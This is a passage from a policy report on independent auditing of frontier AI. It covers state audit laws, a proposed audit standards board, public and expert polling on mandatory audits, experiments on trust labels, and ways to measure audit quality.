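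The act bars a "financial interest" in either direction between evaluators and developers but does not define the term. A purely scientific collaboration might be allowed, although the Malackowskis also think the act forbids evaluators' research relationships with developers. The free model access that several evaluators receive and Accenture's agreement to promote Anthropic's tools are harder to classify.

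Business groups cited the lack of standards as a reason to wait. At a hearing on AB 1405, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature". According to Citizen Portal, she argued that a register without clear standards would lead to audits of inconsistent quality and breed distrust. The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, compared registered AI auditors to the financial auditors that businesses couldn't work without.

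Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, give a different reason to be wary of detailed rules. They expect standards written today to be inadequate within a year. Early tests of language models, for example, assumed that a system that only produced text couldn't carry out a long project by itself. In 2023, a program called AutoGPT linked several copies of a model so that they could pursue plans with many steps, which the earlier tests had not covered. A fixed standard can also reveal the test questions, which then end up in training data.

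Developers are releasing models now, which weakens the case for waiting. Without an outside standard, an auditor can only check whether a developer has kept its own promises. A law can already require auditors to state what they didn't examine, choose their own samples and report any restrictions on access, because these rules don't depend on the latest technology. It could leave the list of dangerous abilities to test for and the pass marks to a body that can update them every few months.

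The rules could also conflict. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, warn of a growing patchwork of state laws. Illinois partly addresses this by letting developers follow a federal law instead, if the state finds that the federal audit and reporting requirements are at least as strict as its own. California's agency must try to accept audits prepared for other purposes if they meet its requirements. Such rules save money, but a developer could use one narrow audit to meet all the requirements.

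### A supervisory board for auditors

Manheim and colleagues want a permanent AI Audit Standards Board. They distinguish the standards auditors use to check AI systems from those developers follow. The board would maintain the audit standards and adapt them as models change, with advice from developers, auditors, governments and the public. It would also have auditors examine how a company develops its models and whether its staff take safety seriously, as aviation and nuclear regulators do, because testing a finished product can miss faults that arose during training.

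They prefer an independent board to one run by the industry, which they think would lack credibility. Accounting, aviation, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals have independent bodies that maintain standards. But they acknowledge that companies in such industries have sometimes captured their regulators. A board for frontier AI would be especially vulnerable to capture, since many of the people who understand the subject work for a few developers or hope to.

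Earlier versions of California's SB 813 would have created something similar, a state AI Standards and Safety Commission, but the legislature gave the task to an existing agency. That agency must set up working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It can decide who becomes an IVO and investigate complaints, so it has some of the powers of the board that oversees American financial auditors. That board also routinely inspects audit firms' work, but the California laws do not provide for routine inspections of AI audits.

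Cost is an argument against a separate board. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reported an official estimate that an earlier version of the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. If five frontier developers each bought a $450,000 audit, they would spend $2.25 million in total, less than the cost of the register. This comparison exaggerates the burden, because the register also covers auditors of many other AI systems, such as hiring tools. A national board could spread its costs more widely still.

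A cheaper alternative is for auditors to check each other. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators should share their results so that others can judge their quality. Developers would then have to let a second evaluator see confidential evidence. Rivals might review each other leniently if they expect to be reviewed in turn, so a board that could choose the reviewer and act on the findings would be a stronger check.

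## Surveys of the public, experts and auditors

Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports strong public support for mandatory audits. In a June 2026 poll of 1,690 American adults, 89 per cent supported requiring AI companies to have their most powerful systems "reviewed by independent, third-party evaluators before deployment", including 53 per cent who supported it strongly. Polls like this help to predict whether an audit law will be popular, but they don't show whether the audits would find anything, or whether people would still trust them after learning who chooses and pays the auditor.

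### Polls on testing and review

Other polls had similar results. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, 65 per cent said companies should be "required to submit" their most advanced models for government review before release, while 22 per cent preferred voluntary review. Jefferson Public Radio, citing a Carnegie survey, reports that roughly three in four Californians said in spring 2026 that the government should require testing of advanced models. A year earlier, *Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025) found high levels of anxiety and uncertainty in the state about AI's specific effects. In Britain, 89 per cent of people surveyed by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, wanted an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, according to TechRound.

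The size of the majority depends on the question.

| Pollster | What respondents judged | For | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | Independent review before deployment | 89% | 11% | No such category |
| AI Policy Institute | Required, not voluntary, government review | 65% | 22% | 14% |
| AI Policy Institute | Safety standards led by government, not companies | 62% | 24% | 14% |
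| AI Policy Institute | Government testing for national security risks | 59% | 23% | 18% |

Before the last question, the pollsters gave an argument for each side, including critics' view that testing could give the government too much influence over companies and slow down American AI. Support among Democrats was 56 per cent. The Institute for Family Studies' *By 20 to 1 Americans Want the White House to Safety-Test AI* found that 79 per cent of Kamala Harris voters supported safety evaluations before release. The polls covered different groups and asked different questions, so the wording may explain only part of the gap.

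*The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) gives a cleaner comparison, from a survey that twice offered voters an identically worded ban on local data centres. The ban was chosen by 57 per cent when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, and by 38 per cent when the alternative was data centres with safety rules. Support for audits could shift just as much if pollsters paired them with a different alternative, such as publishing more or inspections by government.

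Many people also have no settled view. When Verasight asked whom respondents trusted more to determine whether a particular model was safe, 56 per cent said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion, 30 per cent chose the government and 14 per cent chose Anthropic, the developer. If the question about independent review had included a similar "no opinion" option, support would probably have been well below 89 per cent.

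How pollsters find respondents can also affect the results. The AI Policy Institute used panels of people who had signed up to take online surveys, then weighted the answers to match the population on characteristics such as age, education and past vote. Its margin of error of 4.2 percentage points covers chance variation, but not the possibility that people who join online panels think differently about technology from people who don't.

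### Independent experts or the government

Citing a 2025 Gallup survey, Brundage and colleagues write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that Americans prefer independent expert evaluation to both self-assessment by companies and direct government testing. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* leads with the survey's finding that 80 per cent of adults would keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, while 9 per cent would put speed first. According to Longterm Wiki's *Failed and Stalled AI Policy Proposals*, Gallup carried out the survey between 25 April and 5 May 2025, and 97 per cent agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules. The 80 per cent figure is more useful, because respondents had to weigh the rules against slower development.

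Most of the other polls show distrust of self-assessment more clearly than a preference for private auditors over the state. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters who should lead on safety standards, they could choose the government evaluating companies, companies evaluating themselves, or "not sure", with no option for independent auditors. The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults, found that people ranked scientific bodies and regulators above developers as the ones who should decide about advanced AI. This suggests support for outside judgement in general, but not specifically for auditing by firms that developers hire, which are quite different from scientific bodies.

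Fathom, the non-profit behind California's IVOs, has polled Americans on private auditors. Its *Independent Verification Organizations (IVOs)* reports that 67 per cent had a positive impression of the idea and 17 per cent a negative one. Fathom promotes the idea, and its summary of the results omits the sample size and the question. The summary describes an IVO as "independent" and "expert-led", words that few people would object to. Respondents might react differently if they learned that the developer picks the IVO and can switch to another. Fathom itself warns in a later announcement, *New Poll*, that standard polling "tends to surface easy agreement on abstract principles".

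A pollster could test this by telling half of the respondents that "an independent auditor" had examined a model and the other half that "an auditor chosen and paid by the developer" had done so. Both descriptions fit an audit under the Illinois act. If support were much lower in the second group, the high support in existing polls would partly reflect an idea of independence that the law doesn't provide.

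### Experiments with labels and certificates

Besides polling people about auditing in general, researchers can show them an AI product with or without a label and compare their reactions. In 2023, Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people about certification labels for AI and then surveyed 302 more. In the survey, a label increased people's stated trust in AI and their willingness to use it, especially when the AI made high-stakes decisions.

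However, *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), which draws on interviews about AI labels, discusses an experiment by Wischnewski and colleagues that found no evidence that labels increase trust. They suggested that a label works best on systems people consider moderately trustworthy and has little effect on trust in systems they already strongly trust or distrust. If so, a rigorous audit may not help a developer regain the public's trust after a serious incident, even if the developer has fixed the problem.

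Calling an AI system "trustworthy" can also improve some attitudes towards it, even when no audit supports the label. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) gave 478 people guidelines for AI in cars that described it as either "trustworthy" or "reliable", then asked them to judge three scenarios and answer questions about the technology. The choice of word made no significant difference to how they judged the scenarios. But those who read "trustworthy" expected the AI to be easier to use and saw it as more benevolent, a quality people normally look for in other people.

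### Whether people can tell a strict audit from a weak one

A label should raise trust only as much as the audit behind it justifies. Suppose half of all AI products are safe. A strict audit passes 90 per cent of the safe products and 10 per cent of the unsafe ones, so a product that passes has a 90 per cent chance of being safe. A weak audit also passes 90 per cent of the safe products, but it passes 80 per cent of the unsafe ones, so a product that passes has only about a 53 per cent chance of being safe. That is barely higher than the 50 per cent chance for an unaudited product.

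If people see the same label in both cases and conclude that the product is 70 per cent likely to be safe, they trust the strictly audited product too little and the weakly audited one far too much. Developers then have a reason to buy the weak audit, since it earns the same trust at a lower price. In the model by Alalawi and colleagues, users' trust makes regulators diligent only because users can tell diligent regulators from lax ones.

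Scharowski's comparison of labelled and unlabelled AI can't show whether people make this distinction, because it didn't vary the strictness of the audit. Dorsch and Deroy didn't vary the audit either, only a word. A better experiment would have at least three groups. One would see a product with no audit, another a product whose auditor had read the company's documents for three weeks, and a third a product whose auditors had spent a year inside the company with full access. If trust rose equally in the second and third groups, people would be responding to the label rather than the quality of the audit.

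The AI Assurance Levels are meant to show such differences, but they could also confuse people. AAL-1 is the lowest level, and a customer who sees "Level 1" on a product could easily take it for the highest. Professional buyers, insurers and regulators have more reason to learn the scale, so researchers should test labels on them as well as on the public.

### What auditors and experts say

In 2022, Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini published an early survey of people who audit algorithms or do closely related work. They listed 438 individuals and 189 organisations, received 152 answers to an anonymous survey and interviewed 10 leading figures. They warned that without clear standards, outsiders can't easily verify claims that a system has been audited. They recommended mandatory independent audits against defined standards, publication of key findings, and possibly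 accreditation for auditors. Auditors know more about audits than the public does, but mandatory audits would bring them more work, so their support for that requirement is weaker evidence than their accounts of how audits go wrong.

In 2023, Jonas Schuett and colleagues sent 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society a list of 50 practices that leading AI developers might adopt. Of the 51 who replied, 98 per cent agreed that the developers should have their models audited by third parties. The 41 who didn't reply may have been less enthusiastic. In the extreme case that all of them disagreed, support would have been about 54 per cent. Both surveys predate embedded evaluators and the audit laws of 2026, so they can't show what auditors think of the current terms.

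An open letter is weaker evidence than a survey of what a profession believes. According to Jefferson Public Radio, the more than 200 researchers and evaluators who called for editorial control and employee-level access included a former OpenAI whistleblower and the head of a United Nations scientific panel on AI. Their signatures show that prominent people hold this view, but not how common it is, because nobody counts the people who read a letter and decide not to sign it. The long list of authors on *Frontier AI Auditing* isn't a poll of experts either, since most of them don't necessarily endorse every claim, according to a note on its first page.

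Surveys of auditors are most valuable when they reveal facts missing from the public record. In New York, auditors told researchers about audits that employers had never posted. Evaluators of frontier models could also report how often a developer had shortened a test, withheld a document or asked for changes to a conclusion. Because they depend on developers for access, they might be more candid in an anonymous survey than in public. But so few organisations do this work that a developer might recognise an evaluator from its description of a single test. Researchers would therefore have to combine answers from several organisations and leave out dates and the names of models.

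### Stated trust, behaviour and accuracy

In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 56 per cent of voters were more concerned than excited about AI, while Fathom reports that nearly 70 per cent of Americans use it. If both figures hold for the same population, at least a quarter of Americans use AI despite being more concerned than excited about it. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) reports that AI use has increased significantly over the past year.

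Their answers can still be sincere. Someone may want every company to undergo audits but see no point in being the only one to give up a useful chatbot, especially when the worst risks fall on people who never use it. But a developer that loses no customers by refusing an audit has little commercial reason to accept one. To measure commercial pressure from customers, researchers could offer people a real choice between an audited service and a slightly cheaper unaudited one, and record which they pay for.

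Consumers sometimes change what they buy after a safety failure. In 2008, a Chinese producer sold baby formula contaminated with melamine, and thousands of babies needed hospital treatment. Brundage and colleagues write that Chinese consumers distrusted domestic milk products for at least a decade afterwards, and that government recalls did not restore their confidence. Careful producers lost business along with the guilty one. A single serious failure in an AI audit could likewise reduce trust in good auditors.

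Audits can also influence companies when consumers ignore them. To sell many kinds of goods in the EU, manufacturers need the CE mark, which declares that a product meets EU safety rules. Retailers and insurers ask for the supporting documents, and shoppers can benefit from the mark without looking for it. For frontier AI, the decisions of large business customers, insurers and government buyers may therefore matter more than the public's reaction to a label.

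An audit can be inaccurate even if all of these groups trust it. Brundage and colleagues cite research from several industries in which auditing made companies' claims more credible than self-reporting alone. But that research measures how credible the claims seemed, and an inaccurate audit can also seem credible, as inflated credit ratings did before 2008. An auditor that lists what it couldn't check might seem less trustworthy than one that issues a clean certificate without explanation, even though the list makes its report more useful.

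People could better judge how far to trust auditors if they could see how well auditors perform. Brundage and colleagues want developers, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of audit quality. These would include checks on whether a report gives enough detail for someone with similar access to repeat the work, and whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Auditors who rely on the same flawed test can agree and still miss the same fault, so the assessors would also need to give auditors some models with planted faults and publish how many each auditor found.
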